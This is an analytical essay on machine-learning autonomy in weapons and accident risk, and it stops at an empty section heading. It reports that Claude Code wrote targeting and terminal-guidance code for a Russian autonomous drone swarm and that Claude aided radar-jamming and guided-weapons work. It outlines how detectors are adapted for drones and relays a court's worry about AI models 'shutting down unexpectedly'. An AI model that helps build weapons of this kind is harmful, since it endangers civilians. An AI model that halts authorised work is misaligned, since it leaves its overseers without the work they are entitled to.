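# The use of machine-learning autonomy research in weapons, and the risk of accidents

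## Autonomous weapons and what counts as an accident

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human decision once someone has activated it. A few have existed for decades. Israel has had the Harpy, a drone that searches for enemy radars and destroys them, since the early 1990s. Newer weapons rely increasingly on machine learning, the family of methods that also lets cars, warehouse robots and camera drones act on their own. Many of these methods are dual-use, meaning they have both civilian and military uses. A program that keeps a camera drone pointed at a skier can, with different training, keep a weapon pointed at a truck.

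Researchers disagree about whether autonomous weapons will make war safer or more dangerous. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), the defence analyst Paul Scharre traced the disagreement to two intuitions most people have about machines. One is that automation is reliable. Autopilots made flying safer, while human drivers were killing more than 30,000 people a year in the United States. The other is that a machine does exactly what it was programmed to do, even when the situation has changed and the instruction no longer makes sense. Scharre thought both were right, often about the same machine, which may outperform a person in normal conditions but fail badly outside them. A weapon that failed this way could kill civilians or friendly forces, or escalate a crisis.

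### Which weapons are autonomous

Public debate about autonomous weapons often uses the US military's definition. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the directive that governs these weapons in the United States, defines a weapon system as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage (attack) targets "without further intervention by an operator". As the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes, this definition depends on the operator's role and hardly at all on how sophisticated the technology is. A land mine would arguably meet the definition, but the directive explicitly excludes mines.

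At the United Nations, governments have been working on a common definition in a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS). The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) describes such a system as an integrated combination of weapons and other components that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. An earlier draft had dropped "identify". According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*, the chair's team restored it and added a sub-paragraph to address concerns that an extra condition would exclude some weapons. The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript of the chair's remarks at a later meeting. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) had already backed the draft, and its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) calls the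 draft's definition "workable and principled".

The main difficulty is deciding what it means to "select" a target. Under the US directive, a person who picks out one particular formation of enemy tanks has selected the target, even if software then decides which tank to hit first. If the person instead tells the weapon to attack any tank of a given model, the weapon is autonomous because the person has not selected the target. Another United Nations transcript records that the experts in Geneva worked from a similar understanding, in which a "specific group" of targets is one that the people planning or carrying out the attack have determined themselves. Terminal guidance software therefore does not make a weapon autonomous, since it steers the weapon through the last stretch to a target a person has already chosen.

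Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* imagines a brigade that launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation spotted twenty minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. If the swarm then hunts them one by one, it is unclear whether it is still carrying out the human's choice or making its own. There is also a dispute over whether the definition should cover software that picks targets and sends other weapons to hit them. In *Defining Autonomy*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande argue that it should, because such software will increasingly make the decision to strike.

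### In, on and out of the loop

A weapon with a human in the loop waits for a person to approve each attack. One example is the Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril that can recognise and track targets by itself. According to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, cited by Just Security, an operator still decides whether it attacks.

With a human on the loop, the machine attacks by itself while a person watches and can stop it. An attentive driver supervises a self-driving car in the same way, using the steering wheel or brake pedal to intervene. A military example is the US Navy's Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that can fire automatically at missiles close to a ship when the crew has no time to approve each burst. How well supervision works depends on speed. An attentive driver can stop a slow car from running people down, but Scharre called the chance to grab the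 wheel at highway speed in dense traffic "merely the illusion of control".

When a human is out of the loop, no one can observe the machine and stop it in time. Someone who leaves an ordinary thermostat running during a week away finds out only on returning whether it kept the right temperature. A military example is the Harpy, a loitering munition, which is a single-use drone that circles an area, finds a target and crashes into it. Its users choose the search area and set it to look for radars, but they do not choose which radar it attacks. Scharre contrasts it with the HARM, an American missile that also homes in on radar signals but counts as semi-autonomous because a person has chosen the target.

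Weapons with a human on or out of the loop are autonomous weapons, and those with a human in the loop are not. The same hardware can fall into different categories depending on how people use it. A thermostat that its owner can watch and adjust by phone is supervised only while the owner is watching. Anduril has marketed the Altius as having an "operator on the loop", even though its users reportedly keep a person in the loop. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out before the 2023 revision that the phrase "human in the loop" had never appeared in US defence policy. The Pentagon instead uses the terms "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised" weapons.

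### What machine learning contributes

An older weapon follows rules that engineers wrote out in full, such as "attack if the signal matches a radar on this list". Nobody can write such rules for recognising a camouflaged truck from any angle in any weather, so engineers use machine learning instead. They build a model, usually a neural network, which is a large mathematical function with millions of adjustable numbers. A computer then tunes those numbers on data until the outputs are good enough.

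An autonomous machine can use such models for several jobs. Perception means identifying objects in raw camera, radar or heat-sensor readings. In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) list soldiers, tanks and aircraft among the things that learned models can recognise in live sensor feeds. Navigation means planning a route and working out where the machine is, sometimes by comparing the ground below with stored images when satellite signals fail. Tracking means following one object from frame to frame, even after it has passed behind a tree. The last job is choosing an action, such as turning, waiting, attacking or breaking off. A weapon may use a learned model for one of these jobs and ordinary code for the rest. Wood and colleagues therefore argue that critics should name the particular system they object to, since an objection to one kind often does not apply to another.

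Supervised learning is the usual method for perception. Engineers collect examples, such as photographs of vehicles, and people label each with the right answer. The model guesses, the computer measures how far the guess is from the label (the "loss"), and it then shifts the model's numbers slightly in the direction that makes the loss smaller. With n examples, where xᵢ is a picture, yᵢ its label and f the model, training looks for the version of f with the lowest average loss:

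(1/n) × Σ loss(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Reinforcement learning needs no labelled answers. The model acts, generally in a simulator at first, and receives a score called a reward. A drone learning to fly a course might earn a point for each gate it passes and lose ten for a crash. Training looks for the way of acting that gives the highest expected total, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where each r is the reward at one step and γ, a number a little below one, makes later rewards count for less. This suits flying and manoeuvring, where the benefit of a good move may come only several seconds later and no one could label every move as right or wrong. Engineers specify what they want through the labels in supervised learning and through the reward in reinforcement learning, so a model trained by reinforcement learning is not trained to do or avoid anything they forgot to reward or punish.

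### What an accident is

An accident is harm caused by a weapon behaving in a way its makers or users did not intend. Scharre defines failure similarly, but without requiring harm, as a loss of effective control in which the system no longer does what its operator intends.

Official American terms are broader. The Department of Defense uses "failure" for any loss of intended function, whatever the cause, including coding errors, human error, and enemy cyber-attacks, jamming and decoys. An "unintended engagement" is the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to target, and it includes unacceptable levels of collateral damage. A missile that pursues a friendly aircraft and misses would count, even though nobody is hurt. These categories suit engineers, who have to prevent bad outcomes whatever the cause, but they are too broad for measuring how much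 harm the machines' own behaviour causes. That requires separating accidents from four other things.

In misuse, the weapon does what its user intends, but the intended act is wrong, such as an attack on a village. In sabotage, someone tampers with the weapon, perhaps by taking over its controls or hiding malicious code in a component. The makers and users do not intend the resulting harm, so sabotage would count as an accident under a literal reading of the definition. The definition should therefore exclude harm that someone causes by tampering with the weapon.

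Expected collateral damage is harm to civilians that a commander foresaw and accepted when ordering an attack. The law of war forbids such harm when it is excessive compared with the military advantage. Whether or not the harm is lawful, it is not an accident, because the weapon did what the commander expected.

It is harder to say whether an operator's error counts as an accident. If a soldier mistakes a tractor for a gun carrier and marks it as the target, and the missile hits the tractor, the error is the soldier's, because the machine worked. But machines can lead people into error. In 2009 the airspeed sensors on Air France Flight 447 froze and the autopilot disengaged. The pilots misread the state of an aircraft that was flying normally and stalled it, and it crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Scharre blamed this partly on poor displays and on automation whose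 workings the crew could not see. If a weapon's display misleads its operator in a similar way, the harm is at least partly an accident, even though a person made the last wrong decision.

Suppose a drone ordered to attack army trucks hits a baker's van. The strike is an accident if the drone's perception model mistook the van for an army truck, but operator error if a person selected the van on a screen. The ICRC gives the harder example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while but has returned to civilian use by the time of the strike. If a person chose the bus using old information, the mistake is human, but if the weapon was meant to identify military vehicles and misclassified the bus, the deaths are an accident. The ICRC wants to limit the targets of autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships, partly because their status is much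 less likely to change.

Suppose a drone searching for tanks correctly identifies one and destroys it, killing six people at a market stall next to it. The deaths are expected collateral damage if the commander knew about the market and went ahead, but an accident if the commander believed the area was empty. The second case is an accident even though the drone did precisely what its makers built it to do, because the definition requires only that the behaviour depart from the intentions of either its makers or its users, and the users never intended an attack at that place and moment. A human in the loop would at least have had a chance to see the stall.

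Decoys are the hardest case to classify. If a weapon destroys an inflatable tank that an enemy has put in a field, the attacker has wasted a munition. That is a failure in the Pentagon's sense, but it is not an accident because there is no harm. If the inflatable tank is in a hospital yard and patients die, the deaths count as an accident for which the enemy shares the blame. The case resembles sabotage because the enemy meant to deceive and may also have intended the deaths. But the enemy changed what the sensors picked up without touching the weapon, and the weapon's own software misidentified the decoy. Deception is also normal in war, and the Department of Defense requires its weapons to work as anticipated "against adaptive adversaries". False satellite-navigation signals should be classified like decoys, while malicious code is a form of sabotage. Limiting the word "accident" to harm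 that nobody wanted would give a lower count.

### The argument in five premises

Those who expect accidents to do more harm in future rely on an argument with five premises.

1. Autonomy research is entering weapons. Methods that researchers developed for civilian drones, cars and robots now help weapons find, follow and reach targets. In Ukraine, CSIS reports, automatic target recognition and navigation assistance are already routine.
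2. Learned systems fail in ways that are hard to foresee. Engineers cannot test every situation, and a model may go wrong under distribution shift, a difference between the data it was trained on and the conditions it meets in use.
3. Accidents have done limited harm so far because the weapons were few, small, bounded in space and time, or supervised. All of this holds down what Scharre calls damage potential, the harm a failing system could do before a person can correct it. On numbers, ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) cites activists who say that drones able to strike independently have seen use in select instances, without a wide rollout.
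4. Those limits are loosening. Armies are buying more of these weapons, building some with longer reach and heavier payloads, and moving people from in the loop to on it or out of it.
5. Safeguards are not improving as fast. Safeguards here include testing, human supervision and law. On the last of these, Brazil's ambassador Frederico Meyer said at the November 2026 talks that "technology is moving faster than diplomacy".

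The conclusion is that the expected harm from accidents will grow. "Expected" has its statistical meaning, an average over what might happen, so a quiet year would not refute it. For a given year the quantity is a product:

expected harm = N × p × d

The expected harm from accidents is N × p × d, where N is the number of attacks that autonomous weapons make, p is the chance that an attack ends in an accident, and d is the average harm per accident. On the first premise, N will rise, and on the fourth, both N and d will. The second is a reason to think that p is above zero and hard to measure in advance. The third is a reason to treat a mild record so far as weak evidence about the future. On the fifth, p and d will not fall fast enough to make up for the rest. If armies make ten times as many autonomous attacks and the accident rate halves, expected harm rises fivefold, assuming the average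 harm per accident stays the same. If the rate instead falls to a twentieth, expected harm halves. The formula covers only accidents, so a person could accept all five premises and still believe that autonomous weapons will kill fewer civilians than the soldiers, shells and bombs they replace.

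## How research on autonomy reaches weapons

People who think autonomy research is entering weapons often say that civilian and military AI are converging. This can mean that weapons builders reuse civilian results, such as a published method for spotting vehicles in video. It can also mean that military funding leads scientists to work on problems they would otherwise have left alone, or that weapons makers and AI developers are becoming the same organisations.

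The claims about reuse, funding and ownership can each be true without the others. For example, an army can download a published model it did not fund, and a defence ministry can fund a laboratory for years without getting a weapon from it. The argument about accidents strictly requires only the claim about reuse, but funding and ownership affect how quickly reuse happens and whether anyone can refuse it.

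### From a published detector to an attack drone

Object detection means finding things in a picture and drawing a box around each one. Early neural-network detectors proposed about two thousand regions that might contain something and then classified them all, which took too long for a moving machine. In *You Only Look Once* (2016), Redmon, Divvala and colleagues did the whole job in one pass through a single network. It divides the picture into S × S cells and predicts B boxes for each cell. A box consists of five numbers, four for its position and size and one for confidence. The network also gives every cell a probability for each of C kinds of object, so the amount of output per picture is

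S × S × (5B + C)

With the paper's settings (S = 7, B = 2, C = 20), that comes to 1,470 numbers. A desktop graphics card could process 45 pictures a second. Joseph Redmon, the lead author, stopped doing computer vision research in 2020, citing military applications and privacy.

An engineer who wants to find tanks can start from a detector that someone else has trained on everyday photographs. Because it already responds to edges, wheels and outlines, the engineer only has to continue the training on a much smaller set of labelled military pictures. This step, called fine-tuning, minimises the same average loss as ordinary supervised learning, but from a better starting point. The engineer then stores the model's numbers less precisely, so that it runs fast enough on a small, low-power computer connected to a drone's camera.

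In flight, the detector draws boxes around possible targets, a tracking program links each box from one frame to the next, and guidance code turns the box's position into steering commands. On current Ukrainian attack drones, according to Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026), the operator locks the target and the software handles terminal guidance, flying the last few hundred metres, where jamming can cut the video link. If software also chooses the target, the drone becomes an autonomous weapon, although the tracker and the guidance code may be the same.

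Computers suitable for autonomous weapons are sold openly. Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024) point out in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* that the Russian Lancet, a loitering munition, tracks targets with a Jetson TX2. The TX2 is a module about the size of a credit card that the American chipmaker Nvidia designed for robots and other small machines.

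When an enemy jams or fakes satellite signals, a drone can still reach the right area by comparing the ground below with stored images, a technique called map matching. In his introduction to Gordon's *It's Time to Rein in Lethal AI Drones* (2026), Nick Turse describes a reported Ukrainian plan to close Moscow's airports with nightly swarms of about 1,000 drones. The drones would navigate by map matching and then dive at whatever resembled the stored picture of the target. Ukraine had not launched such an attack by late August 2026. By Turse's account, autonomous Russian drones had killed three people a month earlier.

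A small team in Russia followed most of this route in 2026 with help from Claude, an AI model made by the American company Anthropic. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) says the team members were probably freelancers who did both civilian and military work. They wanted to build a swarm of first-person-view attack drones, which carry a camera and crash into their targets. They collected Ukrainian combat footage and trained a classifier on it to separate "enemy" from "friendly", with Russian systems listed as friendly. They rented a graphics processor for the training and prepared single-board computers to run the software. Claude Code, a version of Claude for programming, wrote and tested code for them, including code for terminal guidance and coordination between the drones.

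The design had no human in the loop. A small language model on board would decide whether to attack, observe or return to base, and the software could select targets, including people, and order the detonation. Anthropic found simulation tests and code loaded onto real circuit boards, but it does not report that the swarm flew. It could not verify the developers' claim that they had funding from Russia's defence ministry and two state funding bodies. Anthropic banned their accounts and has since added filters for weapons work. The developers presumably still have the code, since Claude Code saved it directly into their project files.

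This is detailed evidence of reuse, but it covers only one team, and Anthropic sees only the work that passes through its own service.

### Dogfights in simulation and in the air

Reinforcement learning reached fighter aircraft through a programme that was military from the start. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held the AlphaDogfight Trials to test whether software could fly a simulated F-16 in a close-range fight against one opponent. Eight teams competed, and Heron Systems, a small American company, won the final in August 2020. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021) describes the runner-up, an agent (a program that chooses actions) from the arms maker Lockheed Martin.

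The system consists of four neural networks. Three can fly the aircraft, sending commands to the throttle, rudder and other controls 50 times a second. One manoeuvres the aircraft behind the opponent, where the opponent can do little in response. Another flies with more risk to get the most damaging shots, and the third flies with less risk, holding a firing position even when the shots score less. The fourth network selects which of the three flies the aircraft, ten times a second.

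The simulator has no bullets. An aircraft does damage whenever its opponent is inside a narrow cone ahead of its nose, between 500 and 3,000 feet away. At a distance of d feet,

damage per second = (3000 − d) / 2500

The rate is 1 at 500 feet and 0.5 at 1,750 feet. An untrained agent rarely gets into this position, so it would learn very little from the score alone. Pope and colleagues added rewards for pointing at the opponent and for closing in from behind, and penalties for flying too low. Each flying network took up to a month to train, and the selector took up to a week. They trained against 30 opponents and against the agent itself. The finished agent beat a graduate of the US Air Force's F-16 weapons instructor course 5–0.

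A real fight would have been harder because the simulator gave the agent its opponent's position, speed and orientation without sensor noise. The agent's two shooting networks also learned to attack from all sides, including head-on, because their main reward for aiming did not depend on which way the opponent was facing. Pilots have good reason to avoid head-on passes in training, since the aircraft may collide. The Washington Times (2024) reported that an agent that had won all five of its simulated fights against a human had not yet learned the rules that keep pilots safe.

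Pope and colleagues also found that the same network's outputs changed by about 0.000001 when they ran it on a different type of graphics processor. The agent made 50 decisions a second, so these differences accumulated, and it lost some fights that it would otherwise have won. The team dealt with this by cutting off the later decimal places during training. They suspected that the processors rounded numbers differently but did not confirm it.

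DARPA then moved the research to a real aircraft, the X-62A, a two-seat F-16 that software can fly while a safety pilot sits on board. Agents from four developers, which Airforce Technology lists as EpiSci, PhysicsAI, Shield AI and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, used simulated weapons against simulated opponents. Ryan Hefron, who managed the programme, told DARPA (2023) that the team had no major issues but found "some differences compared to simulation-based results". According to The War Zone's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air*, the aircraft made 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023. Engineers reprogrammed the agents almost daily and changed more than 100,000 lines of code.

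In September 2023 the X-62A flew against an F-16 with a human pilot. The aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour, according to Edwards Air Force Base, where the flights took place. The agents could evidently still fly the aircraft outside simulation, with a lot of reprogramming. Neither DARPA nor the Air Force Research Laboratory would say who won, so outsiders cannot tell whether the agents kept the advantage over human pilots that they had in simulation.

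Tests in 2026 dealt with one of the missing pieces, the sensors. *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (D'Urso, 2026) reports that AI agents flew 27 intercepts over eight flights using data from an infrared sensor. *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts* (Ryan, 2026) explains that the X-62A guided itself into position to intercept the target, a T-38 training jet. In July, DARPA (2026) announced that an agent was also flying a standard F-16 fitted with an autonomy kit. A pilot stays in the cockpit and can switch between human and AI control.

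Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge* reports that mock dogfights at close range have become routine. DARPA now wants agents that can fight beyond visual range and in groups, but most published reinforcement-learning work on long-range combat still pits one aircraft against another, according to *Integrating Simulation and Machine Learning for Autonomous Aerial Combat Agents* (2026). Flight data are scarce, expensive and often classified, so researchers depend on simulators. How much of an agent's training carries over to real flight depends on how closely the simulated aircraft, sensors and weapons match the real ones.

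### Racing drones

Meanwhile, civilian researchers were using reinforcement learning to race small drones. In *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (2023), Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues describe Swift, a quadcopter that raced against three champion pilots around a course of gates. One part of Swift estimates where the drone is, using a camera, motion sensors and a network that detects gates. A second, small network turns that estimate into commands for thrust and rotation. The researchers trained this second network in simulation, rewarding it for moving towards the next gate and keeping the gate in view, and penalising it for crashing. Training took less than an hour on a desktop computer.

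Simulated physics is simpler than real physics, and simulated position estimates are less noisy. The team therefore flew the real drone, measured how far its movements and position estimates differed from the simulated ones, added those differences to the simulator and trained the network further. Swift won 15 of its 25 races and set the fastest time. It lost four races by hitting its opponent, four by hitting a gate and two by being slower. The human pilots could often keep flying after a crash and coped with changes in lighting, but Swift had not been trained for either.

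In April 2025 a drone from Delft University of Technology, using a single forward-facing camera, beat three former Drone Racing League champions in Abu Dhabi. Its neural network sent commands straight to the motors, whereas Swift had a conventional controller between the network and the motors.

Swift carried a Jetson TX2, the same model of computer as the Lancet, but this does not show that anyone has put racing software into a weapon. Objects are also easy to find on a racecourse, because the gates stay in place and are not camouflaged. A weapons builder could most readily use this work's fast control, its flight without satellite signals, and its method for correcting a simulator with data from a small amount of real flying.

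### Who pays for the research

The dogfight is a clear case of a military funder choosing a research problem. DARPA sponsored the work of Pope and colleagues, and it picked close-range combat because pilots must master the basic manoeuvres before they go on to harder missions. DARPA's funding has also shaped civilian research. Its desert races for driverless cars in 2004 and 2005 brought together many of the engineers who later built self-driving cars for Google and other companies.

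It is much less clear how far such money steers AI research as a whole. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, warn that military programmes recruit civilian researchers, often without clear disclosure or a way to opt out. In their hypothetical example, university scientists find that a defence-funded laboratory has absorbed their programmes and that they are moving away from open-source research. The example does not show how many laboratories have changed direction.

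China's government tries to join the civilian and military sectors through a policy called military-civil fusion, under which universities and private companies are supposed to share technology with the armed forces. Simmons-Edler and colleagues wrote in 2024 that China had declared the policy foundational to equipping its military with autonomous weapons, and that weapons programmes had drawn in major universities. Because the state is involved in both sectors, it is hard to separate the steering of research from the merging of the sectors.

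Anthropic found Chinese military research of this kind in 2026. One user, whom the company links to research institutions including the Chinese army's Academy of Military Sciences, used Claude to build about 16 software modules for jamming radars and suppressing air defences. Midway through, the user changed the default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan. The user also connected the software to another model on an internal network. The user found an American commercial product useful despite these ties, so military-civil fusion has not replaced the reuse of foreign technology.

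### What AI companies allow

Some American companies already develop AI and sell it for use in weapons. Shield AI, for example, bought Heron Systems, the AlphaDogfight winner, in 2021. Shield AI's agents have flown the X-62A. Its Hivemind software can coordinate drone swarms, and Simmons-Edler and colleagues list it among systems in military use. The companies that build the largest general-purpose models are still separate from the arms industry, but several have relaxed their rules on military use.

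Google promised in 2018 not to develop AI for weapons, after employees protested against its work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme for analysing drone footage. It dropped the promise in February 2025, though its revised principles include human oversight and respect for international law. OpenAI removed an explicit ban on military use from its policies in January 2024, and that December it announced a partnership with Anduril to defend against drones.

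Anthropic kept a restriction on autonomous weapons, which led to a court case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts the dispute from the judges' opinion. Anthropic had relaxed its terms for national security customers, but its contracts still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare". In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department that its AI contracts should permit "any lawful use". On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept similar terms, and the company refused. He declared Claude a supply chain risk on 3 March, and three days later the department ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days.

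Anthropic said that AI was not yet reliable enough for safe use in autonomous weapons. Hegseth argued that the company's restrictions could themselves endanger military operations. The appeals court's majority agreed that this was a serious concern and raised the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly", according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). A commander who depends on a model has reason to worry about that. The possibility is a reason to test the restrictions along with everything else, but it reveals little about whether the model would choose targets correctly if Anthropic removed them.

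Courts have split over two designations of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026) reports that Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one in August 2026, finding "unlawful retaliation". On 25 September the appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other, which rests on a different law. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) found no ruling on the request by the next day.

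The dispute is evidence that AI developers and the military have not become one organisation, since the Pentagon could not get the product on the terms it wanted. Other companies can also see what refusal might cost them, as Anthropic says the designation has lost it billions of dollars in business. The outcome matters less for attack drones than the publicity suggests. Claude is a large model that runs in data centres, while the perception software on a cheap drone is a small network that a competent team can train without any AI company's permission.

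### Whether armies will close off open research

Weapons could also change research. Simmons-Edler and colleagues argue that civilian research would suffer even if autonomous weapons complied with basic military ethics and killed no more civilians than conventional war does. They expect these weapons to become important to military power, and the weapons depend on AI experts, data and chips, which a handful of countries have historically dominated. They predict that governments with an advantage will try to keep it by restricting exports, censoring publications and limiting who may know what. The researchers also think the weapons will spread despite such restrictions.

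Their 2025 successor paper adds that AI is more exposed to this than other fields because its civilian and military uses are unusually close. Much ordinary research can therefore look like a security matter, and officials who are unsure which advances are dangerous may restrict too many of them. The paper mentions publication blackouts and travel restrictions on researchers as possible results.

The 2025 paper proposes stricter oversight of military systems that meet two conditions. First, the system must need machine learning to function, and that machine learning must bring risks such as misidentifying targets or performing worse in unfamiliar places. Second, the system must contribute to decisions about lethal force, with or without human oversight. A detector on a camera drone would be exempt until someone put it into a weapon. The proposal covers more than autonomous weapons, since software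 that only advises a commander could also qualify.

So far the evidence supports only part of the prediction. Governments do restrict exports of AI hardware, as the 2025 paper notes, but it only predicts similar controls on software and algorithms. Air combat research has stayed surprisingly open, although one would expect secrecy there first. Lockheed Martin's team published its reward functions and training settings with DARPA's sponsorship and an Air Force officer among the authors. Secrecy in this field seems to apply more to data from real aircraft than to methods.

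The openness that Simmons-Edler and colleagues want to protect also lets a freelance team find a good detector for free. They propose restricting explicit weapons research and military datasets while leaving basic research alone. That would do little to stop someone who collects combat footage from the internet, as the Russian developers did.

### How much weapons need the newest research

Critics of the convergence argument can point out that much weapons autonomy depends little on frontier research, meaning work on the most capable new models. The Harpy found radars without modern machine learning. American cruise missiles already used map matching in the 1980s. Nvidia released the Lancet's computer in 2017, and fast object detection is older than that. These methods would remain available even if all frontier research stopped.

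Anthropic's own experiments lend the objection some support. In September 2026 the company tested whether AI models could write software to steer a simulated drone into a vehicle 300 to 450 metres away. Each model received a written brief and 12 launches per trial, and could revise its code after every launch. Claude Opus 5, the best performer, hit a parked, brightly coloured car on 80% of launches and a moving one on 47%. It hit a dull-coloured car on only 8%, and no other model hit one. The models all wrote their trackers by hand, and Anthropic notes that none used a learned detector. The better models added proportional navigation, a steering rule that missile engineers have used since the 1950s.

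The simulation's graphics were much simpler than a real scene, and Anthropic warns that low contrast may be harder to handle there than in reality. But the results suggest that frontier models matter because they supply engineering labour to people who would otherwise have to hire it. In an interview carried in Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026), Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said that a year earlier the models "just wouldn't be as good" at improving drone or missile software. Anthropic also found a group in Yemen using Claude in place of human software engineers to develop guided weapons. The group test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and asked Claude within hours why it had failed.

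General-purpose models can now also do part of the flying work. *Project Pilot*, by Anthropic and Andon Labs, divided the job of finding and following a person in an office into five tasks and tested 15 models on them. Algorithms already existed for every task, so it tested whether a model could choose, adapt and combine them. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched or beat a solution by people working with coding agents on four of the five tasks, at least in its best runs. It could not build an accurate map of the office, and when flying a real drone it confidently mistook a wall for a doorway and flew into it. This is an expensive way to do what a small, specialised program can already do. The skill that matters for weapons is combining the algorithms, which used to require an experienced engineer.

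Defenders of military autonomy can reply that safety research reaches weapons too. The racing researchers' method of measuring simulator errors is as useful for preventing crashes as for winning races. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory, the X-62A's safety system lets engineers change an agent and fly it again within hours. A laboratory official called live flights critical to "validate the difference from the simulator". If such practices spread as easily as detectors do, the chance of an accident in each attack could fall even as armies field more autonomous weapons.

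Safety precautions probably do not spread as easily as the autonomy research itself. The X-62A's precautions rely on a safety pilot, a test range and a staff of engineers, which a cheap attack drone does not have. A drone needs some form of perception to find a target but can attack without a safety system, so a builder in a hurry has a reason to postpone the safety work. Some safety features will still spread because armies have a strong interest in protecting their own side. The Russian freelancers, for example, trained their classifier to recognize friendly equipment, even though they left the human out of the loop.

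## How much autonomy weapons have now, and what is increasing it

The Russian freelancers designed a swarm to carry out a whole attack by itself, but most weapons automate only part of an attack. News reports tend to call a drone "AI-powered" no matter which part is automated, so it helps to distinguish four things software can do.

Autonomy in flight means keeping the machine in the air and on its route, and terminal guidance steers it over the last stretch. Software chooses within a class when people specify a kind of target, such as radars or armoured vehicles, and the software picks the individual target. It chooses what to attack at all when it also decides which kinds of target to attack. A weapon is autonomous only if software chooses the target, whether or not people have specified the class.

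| What the software does | Examples | Use by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flies the route | Drones that navigate by map matching | Routine |
| Steers to a target a person chose | Lancet, Tyuvik, many Ukrainian attack drones | At scale |
| Chooses a target within a class | Phalanx and Harpy; camera-guided drones in Ukraine, Russia and Sweden | Phalanx and Harpy in service for decades; camera-guided drones mostly in tests |
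| Chooses what to attack at all | The Russian freelancers' design | No confirmed use |

The oldest weapons in the table have more autonomy than most drones now flying over Ukraine. The Phalanx and the Harpy can choose their own targets without machine learning because fast missiles and active radars are easy to tell apart from everything else. Machine learning has mainly widened the range of targets software can choose, adding trucks, tanks and people.

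### Terminal guidance is now common

The Russian army began using machine vision on its Lancet drones in 2023. The drone stores an image of the target its operator has picked and follows the target if it moves. *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025), by the Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank, describes footage in which a Lancet locked onto an armoured vehicle, swerved at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. In May 2025, Russian developers announced serial production of the Tyuvik, another drone with this kind of guidance. That month a Ukrainian manufacturer who had tested machine vision for almost two years still called it "raw". His drones had trouble following moving targets, and the cameras on first-person-view drones could not recognise a target 500 metres away. The institute concluded that neither the Russian nor the Ukrainian army was using AI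 drones at scale.

The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones* reports that by September 2026, successful strikes with AI guidance had increased tenfold since the start of the year, and Ukrainian units were using more than 70 AI and computer-vision systems to hit targets. The ministry did not give the number of strikes, so the increase may have started from a low base.

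The ministry had also just tested guidance systems from seven companies. Each drone had to fly two kilometres, lock onto a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away and hit it while the pilot kept their hands off the controls. Each company had up to three attempts and needed two hits. Six companies passed, and the ministry recommended their products for purchase.

Passing did not require great reliability. If a drone hits with probability p on each independent attempt, its chance of at least two hits in three is

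3p² − 2p³

A drone that hits its target half the time would pass half the time, and one that hits 70% of the time would pass 78% of the time. The drones did much better than the previous year's, but they may still miss often.

People still choose the targets in nearly all of these attacks. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of New York Times reporting, reports that both armies have used machine vision at scale only for the final stage, after an operator has picked the target. In October, Ukrainian soldiers still described the decision to attack as a human one, according to Radio Europa Liberă's *Ucraina testează drone bazate pe IA* (2026).

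The human's part in an attack can be small. *One click from operator* (Euromaidan Press, 2026) describes a combat trial in which an interceptor drone shot down a Shahed, a Russian long-range attack drone. Software handled 95% of the process from launch to destruction, according to Ukraine's defence minister. A human was still in the loop, but contributed only one click. Armed ground robots are less automated. Ukraine has several thousand ground robots, mostly for carrying supplies and evacuating the wounded, and *Armed robots are now battling on Ukraine's front line* (Noone, 2026) describes the armed ones as remotely controlled.

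### Drones that choose their own targets

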